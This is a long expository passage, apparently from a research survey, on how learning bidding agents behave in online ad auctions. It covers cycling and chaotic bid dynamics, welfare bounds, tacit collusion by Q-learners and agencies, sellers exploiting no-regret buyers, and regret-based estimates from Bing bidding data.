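If A's agent raises its multiplier, B's agent pays more for item 2 and has to cut its bids. C's agent then pays less for item 3 and raises its bids. This makes item 1 more expensive for A's agent, which cuts its bids. B's agent then raises its bids, C's agent cuts its bids, and A's agent raises its bids again.

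In simulations, Paes Leme and colleagues replaced the fixed values with random ones in about the same proportions, because ties between fixed values distort the results. From each of three randomly chosen starting points, the multipliers ended up rising and falling in the same regular cycle. An advertiser in this market would see its costs go up and down even though no advertiser had changed its target and no customer had changed behavior.

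In a ring of four, the agents settle into alternating high and low multipliers, because an agent that bids high keeps the next one low. Five agents can't alternate all the way round, and in simulations their multipliers cycle. The researchers took the idea from biology, where a ring of three genes that each suppress the next can make a cell's protein levels oscillate. When they linked three rings of three agents, the multipliers combined two rhythms that never realigned, so the pattern never exactly repeated.

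The auction format can stop the cycling. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated two linked rings in auctions where the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. The multipliers settled when the weight on the winner's own bid was above about 15%. In a pure first-price auction, they settle at 1 in any market. An agent with multiplier m that pays its own bid has slack of (1 − m) times the value it wins, so its multiplier falls when above 1 and rises when below 1, whatever its rivals do. This proof assumes uniform bidding, which isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction.

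### Markets that work like logic circuits

The three-agent cycle comes from a simulation, but Paes Leme and colleagues also prove, by building logic gates out of agents and items, that some markets never settle.

An output agent bids on two items. It always wins one of them, at a price that depends on the bids of several input agents. The other has a fixed price above the output agent's target rate. If all the input agents bid low, the output agent saves enough on the first item to buy the overpriced one, and its multiplier becomes high. If any input agent bids high, the saving disappears and the output agent's multiplier stays low. The output agent therefore acts as a NOR gate, whose output is on only when every input is off, and any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates.

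The researchers prove that for any network of such gates, there is a market whose stable equilibria match the consistent ways of setting every gate on or off. If no gate depends on its own output, the market settles from almost any starting point. But three agents can form a loop in which each should bid high exactly when the next bids low. No setting satisfies all three, so the bids keep moving unless they start exactly at an unstable equilibrium.

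This requires carefully chosen values and prices, and even a network of three NOR gates took 21 agents. The theorem rules out a general proof that agents of this kind always settle in second-price auctions, but it doesn't imply that real ad markets contain circuits.

### What chaos means here

A chaotic system is harder to forecast than a cycle, even though its rules involve no chance. A tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially until the two paths are unrelated. The multipliers stay within limits, but forecasting them far ahead would require knowing the starting point with impossible precision.

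In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides and colleagues show that agents following the same multiplier rule can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. The circuit's state consists of two voltages and a current, each represented by one agent's multiplier.

The construction has two main parts. The first reproduces the circuit's irregular component by giving an agent many items that nobody else wants, each with its own reserve price. The researchers choose how many items to offer at each price so that the agent's slack follows the required curve as its multiplier rises. The second part is an agent whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus another agent's multiplier. The construction needs this agent because agents mostly hurt each other by raising prices, while in the circuit one quantity can also push another up. It has to react very fast,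 and in the main simulation its bids adjust at 100 times the basic speed.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the market can copy the circuit's rule of motion as accurately as desired. This doesn't by itself prove that the market is chaotic, because a small error in the rule can lead to a very different path. Their evidence for chaos in the market is numerical. In the simulation, the gap between nearby paths grew at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of time, or tenfold every 16 units. They also checked a geometric condition that Zbigniew Galias used in a 1997 computer-assisted proof about Chua's circuit itself. The market appears to meet the condition when the mirror agents are much faster still, but the researchers did not repeat Galias's rigorous error checks.

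The evidence is strong, but the market is very artificial. No seller would choose reserve prices to match the curve of an electronic component.

### Chaos with two advertisers and two items

Real agents update their bids at intervals, and large steps can cause chaos in a much simpler market. Anagnostides and colleagues use the same two advertisers and two items as in the step-by-step example. Each agent now multiplies its multiplier by e^(η·U) after every round, where η is the step size and U is its slack. If both start with the same multiplier m, they always stay equal, and the next multiplier is

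m·e^(η(2 − m)).

m settles at 2 when the steps are small, but alternates between 1 and 3 when η is about 1.1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that for any η of at least 1.61, some starting point returns to itself after exactly three rounds. A 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again.

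The table follows two starting points 1% apart, with η at 1.61.

| Updates | Start at 1.00 | Start at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The proof is complete and the market could easily exist, but the agents' behaviour is artificial. After one update, they pay $5 for an item worth $2, and after the next they bid 4% of the target rate. A sensible agent in a second-price auction would never bid below the target rate, and if the agents follow that rule, the chaos disappears and the multipliers alternate between 1 and 5. The chaos also depends on equal starting points, because otherwise one agent pulls ahead, as in the earlier table. The learning guarantees for such agents assume far smaller steps, around 0.001 for a million auctions.

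An agent with no rivals can also behave chaotically if it takes large enough steps in a market with suitable reserve prices. Anagnostides and colleagues build an example that reproduces the logistic map, a standard model of chaos.

In the simulation with two advertisers, average value and revenue were the same as when the bids settled, because each advertiser kept winning its favourite item and the high and low prices averaged out. With the single agent, value and revenue were both far lower than in the steady state.

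### Half the value without convergence

The factor-of-2 bound for second-price auctions holds even if agents' bids never settle, provided that the agents meet their targets and never bid below the target rate. Agents that follow the multiplier rule can overspend for a while, but by no more than the fall in their multipliers, so over a long period the market achieves at least about half of the best possible value.

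This argument fails for agents with budgets, because they often bid below their target rate or value to save money. Gaitonde and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for these agents. In their model, every agent uses dual gradient descent and never bids above its value. Each round's values come from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds, but can be correlated across advertisers. The result covers first-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions.

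The proof follows c, the budget's shadow price, as each agent's spending moves it up and down.

1. Take any stretch of auctions in which c starts at zero, stays positive and then returns to zero. The rises and falls cancel out, so the agent must have spent about its allowance per auction, however much its bids moved.
2. Because liquid welfare caps an advertiser's value at its budget, the agent contributes about as much in such a stretch as it could on average under any allocation.
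3. When c is zero, the agent bids its full value. If it loses, the winner pays at least that much, so the seller's revenue makes up for the lost value.
4. Liquid welfare plus revenue is therefore at least roughly the best possible liquid welfare, which again means that the market achieves at least about half of the best.

One difficulty is that an agent might happen to save money in the auctions where its advertiser's value is highest. Gaitonde and colleagues show that this can't happen often, because the agent sets c before it sees the next value, and they allow for it with an error term. Ignoring constants, this term is about 4% of the highest possible total value over a million auctions and 34% over 10,000, with ten advertisers and values of up to $1.

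Gaitonde and colleagues show that agents with budgets can each have low regret while the market loses almost all of its liquid welfare. Their welfare guarantee relies on how the algorithm tracks spending rather than on low regret alone. In their simulations with Bing data, the popular optimisation method Adam gave individual agents lower regret than dual gradient descent but produced less liquid welfare.

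Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues (2023), in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, extend the guarantee of one half to agents that have both a budget and an average-cost target. Each agent keeps one multiplier for each limit and uses the one that gives the lower bid. It then updates each multiplier as if that multiplier had set the bid. The target's multiplier starts at the level where the agent bids exactly its target rate, and Lucier and colleagues prove that it never leads to a lower bid than that. So if an agent bids below its target rate, the budget must be the reason, and the argument about stretches of spending applies.

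These agents never break their limits, whatever their rivals do, but they learn more slowly. In an unchanging market, their regret bound over N auctions is of order N^(7/8), compared with √N for some other algorithms. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 178,000 and 1,000 auctions' worth of value. In simulations, the multipliers didn't always settle, but the agents still met their limits and achieved high liquid welfare.

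Both theorems require every agent to use the same algorithm. Lucier and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the platform usually supplies the agents, although an advertiser on a large platform can still face rivals who use outside software.

Fikioris and Tardos (2022), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, allow agents to use different algorithms in first-price auctions, as long as each performs well compared with the best fixed multiplier in hindsight. If every agent matched that multiplier, the best possible liquid welfare would be at most about 2.4 times what the market achieves. According to Gaitonde and colleagues, no known algorithm for agents with budgets can guarantee matching it in every sequence of auctions. Under the best known guarantee, which was a fifth of the benchmark in the earlier example of a $1 allowance, the bound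 rises to about 5.5 times.

A platform also can't easily steer learning agents towards a better path. In their paper on the hardness of finding good equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues consider paths on which an agent with a large surplus over a long period eventually bids more, and prove that it is NP-hard to find one whose welfare is within about 18% of the best.

### Results on convergence

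Most proofs that bids settle are for first-price auctions. Gaitonde and colleagues cite work showing that uniform bidders with budgets converge in these auctions under a suitable update rule. Agents that instead keep to a budget by entering only some of the auctions converge to a Nash equilibrium in first-price auctions too. The revenue from the two methods differs by at most a factor of 2. A comparable result is unlikely for second-price auctions in general, because finding an equilibrium there is PPAD-hard.

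Several results from 2026 concern profit maximisers with no budget or target. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that when mean-based agents bid in first-price auctions, the price ends up close to the second-highest value, provided that the agents' joint record of bids settles. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) removes that condition for a different algorithm, online gradient ascent. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible bid and, after each round, shifts probability towards the bids that would have earned more.

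Ahunbay and colleagues prove that, with fixed values and whole-number bids, the average price ends up at most two bidding steps below the second-highest value. If the highest value is more than two steps above the second-highest, the average price converges to the second-highest value and the strongest bidder wins almost every time. In the earlier example with values of $1 and 50 cents and bids in cents, the average price would approach 50 cents. Only the two strongest bidders have to use the algorithm, as long as the others never bid above their values. In the proof, the agents abandon low bids one after another. The result concerns averages over time, so individual bids may keep moving.

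*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) also studies time averages, but for bidders who don't know each other's values. In that setting, many outcomes are compatible with low regret, so low regret can't explain why gradient learners end up close to the equilibrium in experiments. The paper therefore uses a narrower definition of equilibrium that fits gradient learning.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove that the bids themselves converge, not only their averages. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between zero and $1, and both bid a share k of their value. A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more after a win. The payoff gradient combines these two effects and changes k at the rate (1 − 2k)/k, so k rises at 0.4, falls at 0.6 and settles at the equilibrium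 share of one half. The theorem covers any number of bidders and much more general starting strategies, as long as bids never fall when values rise.

The speed of convergence depends on the number of bidders. With two bidders, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially, but with ten, the bound on that distance shrinks like t^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as long. The proof also requires all bidders to share one strategy and update it together. This assumption fits computing an equilibrium better than it fits a market of competing advertisers. Bichler and colleagues leave open whether bidders who learn separately would converge.

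## Do learning bidders push prices down, and can sellers exploit them?

Some learning bidders push prices down, and sellers can exploit others. In simulated first-price auctions, two agents that learn by trial and error can end up paying about a quarter of what an item is worth, without being programmed to cooperate. In other models, a seller that knows how a bidder learns can collect more than any fixed price would. Both results depend on the learning rule, and researchers have found rules that prevent each of them.

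### Two Q-learners and one item

A Q-learning agent keeps a score for every possible bid, which estimates what that bid will earn now and in the future. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two such agents compete a million times for an item worth $1 to each of them. The agents can bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5 cents. After bidding b and earning profit r, an agent changes the score of that bid to

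0.95·Q(b) + 0.05·(r + 0.99·max Q),

where max Q is the highest score on its list. The other scores stay as they were. The agent almost always uses the bid with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random. It doesn't remember its rival's bids, so it can't learn a strategy of rewarding or punishing the rival.

Theory predicts bids of 95 cents in a single auction under either format. Over 1,000 runs, the second-price auction brought the seller 95 cents on average, but the first-price auction brought only 24 cents.

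Suppose both agents in the first-price auction bid 30 cents, so each wins half the time and earns 35 cents per auction on average. One of them tries 35 cents, wins every time and earns 65 cents. The other now loses, tries different bids and may also arrive at 35 cents. Each then earns 32.5 cents on average, but their scores for 30 cents still reflect the time when that bid earned more, so sooner or later both agents go back to bidding 30 cents.

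In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival pays the same price however high it bids. It has no reason to stay just above the rival, so nothing pulls the bids back down.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for why agents bid competitively in second-price auctions. Agents also reached competitive bids in auctions that are not truthful, where the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, mostly the lower one. This suggests that competitive bidding doesn't depend on truthfulness making the best bid easier to learn. Results changed little when agents could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When second-price agents started with low bids and experimented enough, their bids rose.

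Agents that kept exploring also spent most of their time at low bids, though they kept moving between several levels. The researchers tested this by running 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1% chance of a random bid. Normally that chance starts at 2.5% and shrinks so fast that each agent makes only about 125 random bids in a whole run, so the low bids might have arisen because the agents stopped exploring too early.

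Banchio and Skrzypacz call this tacit collusion, but the low price comes from outdated scores, not from the agents enforcing a deal. Either agent could earn more by staying 5 cents above the other's current bid, and each starts to learn this before the other catches up. With three bidders, low prices were harder to sustain unless the agents put more weight on future earnings.

The seller can repair the scores by telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won. An agent can then update all its scores after each auction. Once the rival bids 35 cents, the score for 30 cents falls after every auction, and the agent has no reason to return to it. In simulations with this change, bids rose to about 90 cents. Google began giving buyers this information when its ad exchange switched to first-price auctions.

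*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the contrast between the two formats comes entirely from Q-learning, while the main ad platforms use budget pacing and controllers. This seriously limits the result, because a pacing agent learns a single multiplier and keeps no scores for individual bids. The simulation shows that low prices can arise without intention to collude, but it can't show how often this happens in advertising.

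### Hiding rivals' bids in search auctions

In search auctions, sellers can instead gain from hiding bids. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, simulated a generalised second-price auction with two ad positions, which get five and two clicks. Three advertisers value a click at $3, $2 and $1, and their Q-learning agents can bid from 20 cents to $3 in steps of 20 cents. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times, for up to 15 million auctions.

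The algorithms an agent can use depend on what the platform reveals. If the platform reveals all the bids from the last auction, an agent can remember them and calculate what it would have earned with other bids. If the platform reveals nothing, the agent can update only its estimate of what the bid it just tried will earn.

| What each agent sees | Bid of the $2 advertiser | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
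| All bids from the last auction | $1.20 | $7.20 |
| Its own last bid and the price it paid | – | $7.79 |
| Only its own profit | $1.51 | $8.76 |
| Competitive benchmark, no learning | $1.60 | $10.00 |

Hiding the bids raises revenue by 22%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the $3 advertiser, which pays the second bid for each of its five clicks.

The $1 advertiser always loses, so its agent's bids wander, as a permanent loser's did in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions. When the agent sees all the bids, it learns that every bid below the $2 advertiser's earns nothing, and its own bids wander over that whole range. The $2 advertiser pays whatever the loser bids. If the $2 advertiser's agent bids $1.20, the loser's bids range from 20 cents to $1 and average 60 cents. If it bid $1.60, they could range up to $1.40 and would average 80 cents if spread evenly. The agent therefore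 bids low to keep its own price down, and the $3 advertiser pays less for its clicks too.

When the platform reveals nothing, the $1 advertiser's agent learns from its own early experiments that bids above $1 sometimes win at a loss. It therefore bids $1 or less, so the higher-bidding agent can raise its bid without paying more.

In explaining this mechanism, the 2023 version of *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* emphasised reward and punishment, because forcing the $2 advertiser's bid up to $1.60 led the $1 advertiser's agent to bid higher, and all the agents returned to their old bids within two to five auctions. A later version gives more weight to the agents' ability to calculate what other bids would have earned. Memory and foresight matter in both explanations. If agents see every bid but ignore future profits, revenue is $8.57, about the same as when they see nothing.

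This helps reconcile the study with Banchio and Skrzypacz, who found that information raises prices. Their agents had no memory, so the extra information could only correct their scores. Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that agents with memory might use it to coordinate instead. The two simulations also use different auction formats, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the market. With three positions that get 100, three and one clicks, hiding bids raised revenue by 82%. Under VCG the increase was 38%, though VCG tended to earn less than the generalised second-price auction. In every version, the agents bid below the competitive benchmark.

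Yahoo used to reveal all bids to search advertisers, whereas Google keeps them private. In September 2020, Google also stopped reporting searches that only a few people had made, citing privacy. By industry estimates, this hid at least 20% of search terms from advertisers. Google's policies in search and on its ad exchange both match those that raised revenue in the respective simulations, but this is not evidence that Google chose them for that reason.

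### Low revenue without collusion

Some ad exchanges reported large revenue losses after they switched to first-price auctions. One possible explanation is that bidding software had learned to collude. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* offers another, based on the assumption that agents maximise expected return on investment, which is profit divided by cost, or (v − p)/p. Advertisers often compare outside bidding companies by this measure.

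Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly between zero and $1, and two of them bid half their value in a first-price auction. The third bidder, with value v, wins with a bid of b if both rivals' values are below 2b, which has a probability of (2b)². Its expected return is

(2b)²·(v − b)/b = 4b·(v − b),

which is highest when b is half of v. So if all three bid half their value, none of them can gain by changing its bid. Profit maximisers in the same auction would bid two-thirds of their value. A lower bid appeals more to a bidder that maximises return because it raises the profit from a win and also lowers the cost that divides it.

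In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder bid their full value, because any price below that gives a positive return. With three return maximisers, the seller earns 50 cents on average in a second-price auction and 37.5 cents in a first-price one. With ten, the seller earns about 82 and 81 cents. The paper also finds that the first-price auction earns less under other distributions of values, and that the gap shrinks as competition grows.

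The researchers also simulated several common learning algorithms competing against copies of themselves and against each other. Bids moved towards the calculated equilibrium and did not fall below it. Conditions in these simulations never changed, and the researchers say their results don't rule out collusion in real markets.

It does show that low first-price revenue alone can't prove collusion, because bidders with this objective would pay less even without colluding. This explanation works only if real agents resemble those in the model. Value maximisers that have only a target and bid uniformly don't, because they bid the full target rate in a first-price auction.

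### Which learning rules keep prices up

Low regret doesn't guarantee competitive prices outside auctions either. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove this in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* for two sellers that repeatedly set prices for similar products. In one version of this market, some no-regret algorithms can keep prices arbitrarily high.

They then identify a property that does prevent it. An agent is domination-avoiding if it learns to stop using an action when some other single action would have earned strictly more in nearly every past round. This is a weak requirement, met by mean-based agents, agents with no swap regret, and versions of multiplicative weights that learn more slowly over time. An agent can also meet it while keeping separate records for a limited number of situations, such as its rival's last price.

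Suppose we delete every action in a game that is strictly worse than some other action whatever the rivals do, then repeat this with the actions that are left. If all players are domination-avoiding, they almost never end up using a deleted action. In the pricing market, only prices close to the competitive one remain.

Q-learning lacks the property because it also counts future profits. An agent can learn that cutting its price would raise its profit now but lead to a price war, and so keep the higher price. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limit of their result, since a sufficiently clever agent would also consider future profits.

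The theorem applies to any finite game, but it does not constrain prices in a simple first-price auction. Any two bids both earn zero when a rival bids higher than either, so no bid is strictly worse than another in every case and the process deletes none.

Results designed for auctions fill part of this gap. If two bidders with values of $1 bid in steps of 5 cents, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulation, and have no swap regret, Ipsen and Skoulakis's formula guarantees the seller at least 85 cents on average in the long run. Their general bound for one-cent steps is 100 trillion auctions. If both bidders use one particular fast algorithm, it falls to about 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

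### One agency for several rivals

Prices can also fall when competing advertisers hire the same company to bid for them. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, model an agency that chooses its clients' bids to maximise their total profit, even if no client asks for collusion. The agency must leave each client at least as well off as if that client bid alone.

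In one example, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and four positions get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In the usual competitive equilibrium of the generalised second-price auction, the second to fifth bids are $3.15, $2.30, $1.60 and $1, and the seller earns $96.

Suppose one agency bids for the top two advertisers. The $4 advertiser's bid affects only the price the $5 advertiser pays, so the agency can cut that bid from $3.15 to just above $2.30. Nobody changes position, and the $5 advertiser saves about 85 cents on each of its 20 clicks.

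If the agency also represents the $2 advertiser, it can cut that bid from $1.60 to just above $1. The independent $3 advertiser then pays less for its position and has less reason to bid for a better one, so its bid falls from $2.30 to $2. The agency's two top clients both pay less. The table gives the seller's revenue when the agency makes only these cuts and when it makes similar cuts under VCG.

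| Advertisers the agency bids for | Generalised second-price | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | $96 | $96 |
| $5 and $4 | $79 | $86 |
| $5, $4 and $2 | $67 | $77 |

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta prove more generally that VCG does better than the generalised second-price auction when an agency bids in this way. If the agency must keep its bids indistinguishable from competitive ones, the two formats raise the same revenue. Competition between agencies does not reliably fix this, because it can leave the auction without any stable set of bids.

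There is market evidence for this route. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions during a period of mergers among the companies that bid for advertisers. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from these mergers cut the platform's revenue by about 11%. In simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024), learning algorithms that bid jointly for several clients also paid the seller less than algorithms that bid independently.

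### How a seller can exploit a learning bidder

The mean-based learning that keeps prices up between rivals also lets the seller manipulate a bidder. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a single buyer. In each auction, the buyer's value is 25 cents half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 50 cents. A seller that charges one fixed price can earn at most 25 cents per auction on average, or $300 over 1,200 auctions.

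Now suppose the seller offers two options, bidding zero and getting nothing or bidding $1 and getting the item. The $1 bid costs nothing in the first 600 auctions and $1 in the last 600. The buyer's agent keeps a separate record for each value and uses the bid that has earned the most so far at that value.

1. When the item is worth $1, the agent always bids $1. It makes a profit in the first half and breaks even in the second.
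2. When the item is worth 50 cents, the bid gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. Its total stays above zero until the very end, so the agent keeps bidding $1.
3. When the item is worth 25 cents, the bid gains 25 cents and then loses 75 cents each time. Its total reaches zero after about 800 auctions, and the agent stops.

The seller collects $200 from auctions 601 to 800, when the agent always buys, and another $200 from the last 400, when the agent buys half the time. The $400 total is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The agent has no regret, because neither always bidding $1 nor always bidding zero would have earned it more at any value.

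Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options and times prices carefully can take almost all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same scheme works for any distribution of values. According to *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extended this to several bidders.

This scheme is easy to spot, and it works only on an agent that will bid more than an item is worth. An agent that never does so is safer, but the seller can still exploit it by running first-price auctions with a reserve price of 50 cents for the first 400 auctions and 25 cents after that. When the item is worth $1, the agent builds up a good record with 50-cent bids in the first 400 auctions. A 25-cent bid then earns the agent 25 cents more each time, but it would take 800 auctions to catch up, so the agent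 overpays until the end. The seller earns $350.

A falling reserve price would look ordinary in an ad auction. Braverman and colleagues note that search companies rarely publish how they set reserves. A company that is the only bidder on its own name may therefore face a seller that adjusts the price to the company's past bids.

### Bidders that resist exploitation

When the item was worth 50 cents, the agent in the example went on losing money, though it could have learned from its own behaviour at 25 cents, when it stopped buying after 800 auctions. Braverman and colleagues build an algorithm that also has no regret about failing to act as it did at a lower value. This is the learning version of having no reason to misreport one's value. The seller's average revenue then can't exceed that of the best truthful auction, which the economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981. With one buyer,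 Myerson's auction is the best fixed price.

Kumar and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ordinary method, online gradient descent, gives bidders the same protection against exploitation by sellers in first-price auctions with changing reserves, if the agent represents its strategy differently. Zhao proved in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (January 2026) that any no-regret algorithm gives this protection if the agent uses that representation.

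Zhao's agent keeps one list of how often to use each bid, such as 25 cents in half of the auctions and 50 cents in the other half, rather than a separate record for each value. It always assigns the higher bids to the higher values. After each auction, it calculates how its expected profit would change if it used each bid slightly more often, then passes these figures to the learning algorithm as if they were the bids' earnings.

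Zhao proves this by comparing the auction the seller ran in each round with a truthful auction constructed for that round. The seller's total extra revenue over these truthful auctions can't exceed the bidders' combined regret. No truthful auction earns more than Myerson's, so the seller's average revenue can't stay above that level. The seller may change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

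Multiplicative weights is exploitable in its usual form, but with a modified form the seller's possible gain over N auctions grows only like √N, compared with N^(3/4) for Braverman and colleagues' algorithm.

The guarantee assumes that every bidder uses such an algorithm, knows how its own values are distributed, and learns all the bids and the auction's rules after each round. Search platforms don't reveal that much. Braverman and colleagues' slower method can work when the agent learns only the result of its own bid. Neither method keeps prices low, because the seller can still charge the best fixed price, which is $300 in the example.

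### When the seller supplies the bidder

The exploitation results assume that the seller knows how the bidding agent learns, which is true of a platform that supplies the agent. Such a platform doesn't need to use free items and falling reserve prices, because it can change the agent directly, as Google did in August 2026. A robust learning rule would protect an advertiser against a seller that manipulates the auction, but not if the same company can replace the rule. Advertisers also can't see which rule their agent follows.

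The theorems on seller exploitation also apply to bidders that maximise profit. A seller has little to gain from tricking an agent that already spends everything its cost target allows.

A platform that runs the bidders itself faces less risk of low prices, because it sees every bid and can choose learning rules that keep prices up, even when it bids for several rivals, as an agency does. Outside agents might learn to bid low or coordinate for their clients, but the platform controls much of the data they learn from. Decarolis and colleagues warn that a platform could train its own tools, such as Performance Max, on better data than outsiders get. In their 2024 simulations, better-informed bidders earned more. An advertiser may therefore do better with the platform's agent, even though the platform profits from the advertiser's spending.

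In an American Economic Association research highlight, Francesco Decarolis said that if platforms offer bidding tools directly to advertisers, the advertisers can bypass the agencies whose size has held prices down. He wants regulators to watch for this. The estimated 11% fall in Google's revenue doesn't account for Google responding this way.

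## Do real bidders behave like rational or learning agents?

Real bidders behave more like slow learners than like the fully rational bidders of auction theory. On Bing, a model that moves each bid a small step towards higher profit predicted bids better than one that always picks the most profitable bid. When ad exchanges switched to first-price auctions, many buyers overpaid for weeks or months. But the evidence that real bidders have low regret is weaker than researchers often suggest. Nearly all the data date from 2020 or earlier, and only one study analyses a platform-run agent separately.

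### Working back from a bid to a value

An ad platform records what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them. A profit maximiser in a truthful auction bids exactly that value. In other cases, a researcher has to estimate values by assuming how bids depend on them, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on that assumption.

Economists have usually assumed that the bids form a Nash equilibrium. If economists know how many clicks each possible bid would have brought and at what cost, they can find the value for which a bidder's observed bid is best. But this assumes that bidders have already found their best bids in a market where rivals, ads and the auction itself keep changing.

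Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an advertiser has low regret, so that no steady bid would have earned it much more over the whole period. For every alternative bid b′, this means that

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where v is the value of a click, ΔP(b′) is the number of extra clicks from always bidding b′, ΔC(b′) is their extra cost, and ε is the advertiser's regret.

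Suppose an advertiser changes its bid often during a week and gets 100 clicks for $120. A steady lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for $80, and a steady higher one 120 clicks for $180. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $2 and $3. If a click were worth less than $2, the advertiser would have done better with the lower bid, which would have saved $40 and lost only 20 clicks. If it were worth more than $3, the higher bid would have been better, since it would have brought 20 more clicks for $60.

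Suppose the higher bid would have cost only $150 in total. The lower bid still implies a value of at least $2, but the higher one implies at most $1.50, so no value fits without some regret. If regret is $5, the only value that fits is $1.75. At that value, the bidder would have earned $60 with either steady bid, instead of $55. If regret is $15, any value from $1.25 to $2.25 fits.

The data therefore give a set of value-regret pairs. Nekipelov and colleagues use the pair with the lowest regret relative to the profit of the best steady bid as their single estimate. In the example, this is a value of $1.75 and a regret of about 8%.

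### What the Bing data showed

The researchers applied this method to a week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Bing, all in the same industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were more likely to use software. Each account had many listings (pairs of an ad and a keyword), each with its own bid.

In a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value. For almost 30% of listings, the estimated regret was practically zero or negative, meaning the changing bids did at least as well as any steady bid. For the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40%. The researchers think bidders were still learning on those listings.

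Kolumbus and Nisan cite this work as part of the evidence that real bids are "largely consistent with no-regret learning". That is a generous reading, since by these figures about a third of listings fell short of the best steady bid by more than 20%. The method also picks the value that makes regret smallest, so the true shortfall could be larger. But a no-regret algorithm can do badly at first, so a single week of data can't rule out learning.

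Even if a model of profit maximisation fits a bidder's behaviour well, the bidder may have a different goal. In the earlier worked example, a researcher who saw only the bids of the value maximiser with a $6 target would conclude that it had no regret and that a conversion was worth $14 to the advertiser. An agent limited by a budget can also look like a profit maximiser with a lower value. To tell these bidders apart, researchers need to see how they respond when the market changes.

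### A check with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people, assigning each a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. Participants competed in groups of five for five ad positions, with one auction a second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. Half of the groups used the generalised second-price auction and half used VCG.

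The regret method estimated values at least as accurately as the equilibrium methods, even under VCG, where the equilibrium prediction is strongest. Participants changed their bids more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew their values and could have entered them once and left them alone.

How well people bid depended on the value they drew. In the second half of the session, participants with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Those with the lowest value lost more than half their possible profit because they kept bidding too much for positions that weren't worth the price. All the methods estimated low values poorly. Estimates from real bids may therefore be least reliable for advertisers that usually appear at the bottom of the page, at least when people set the bids.

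### Predicting the next bid

Researchers can also test a model of behaviour by how well it predicts bids, which doesn't require knowing bidders' true values. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on 13 popular keywords and several thousand active advertisers. They also had estimates of the clicks and costs that other bids would have brought each advertiser.

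They first estimated each advertiser's value from its regret. They then predicted its bids hour by hour with online gradient descent:

next bid = current bid + η × (slope of profit at the current bid).

The model raises an advertiser's bid if a slightly higher bid would have been more profitable. The size of the increase depends on the step size η, which is fitted separately for each advertiser. The researchers compared this model with one in which the advertiser switches to the bid that would have been best in the previous hour, and with machine-learning methods that use only past bids.

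In one test, they predicted the last tenth of each advertiser's bids from the rest. In another, they chose 260 advertisers that bid clearly more by day than by night and predicted their daytime bids from their night-time ones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid.

| Model | Ordinary periods | Shift from night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps towards higher profit | 12.0% | 16.5% |
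| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best steady bid so far | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best method using only past bids | 10.4% | 19.1% |

An advertiser's past bids are the best predictor of its next bids when conditions are stable. The learning model predicts better when conditions change because it responds to clicks and costs, while the other methods' predictions stay close to the night-time level.

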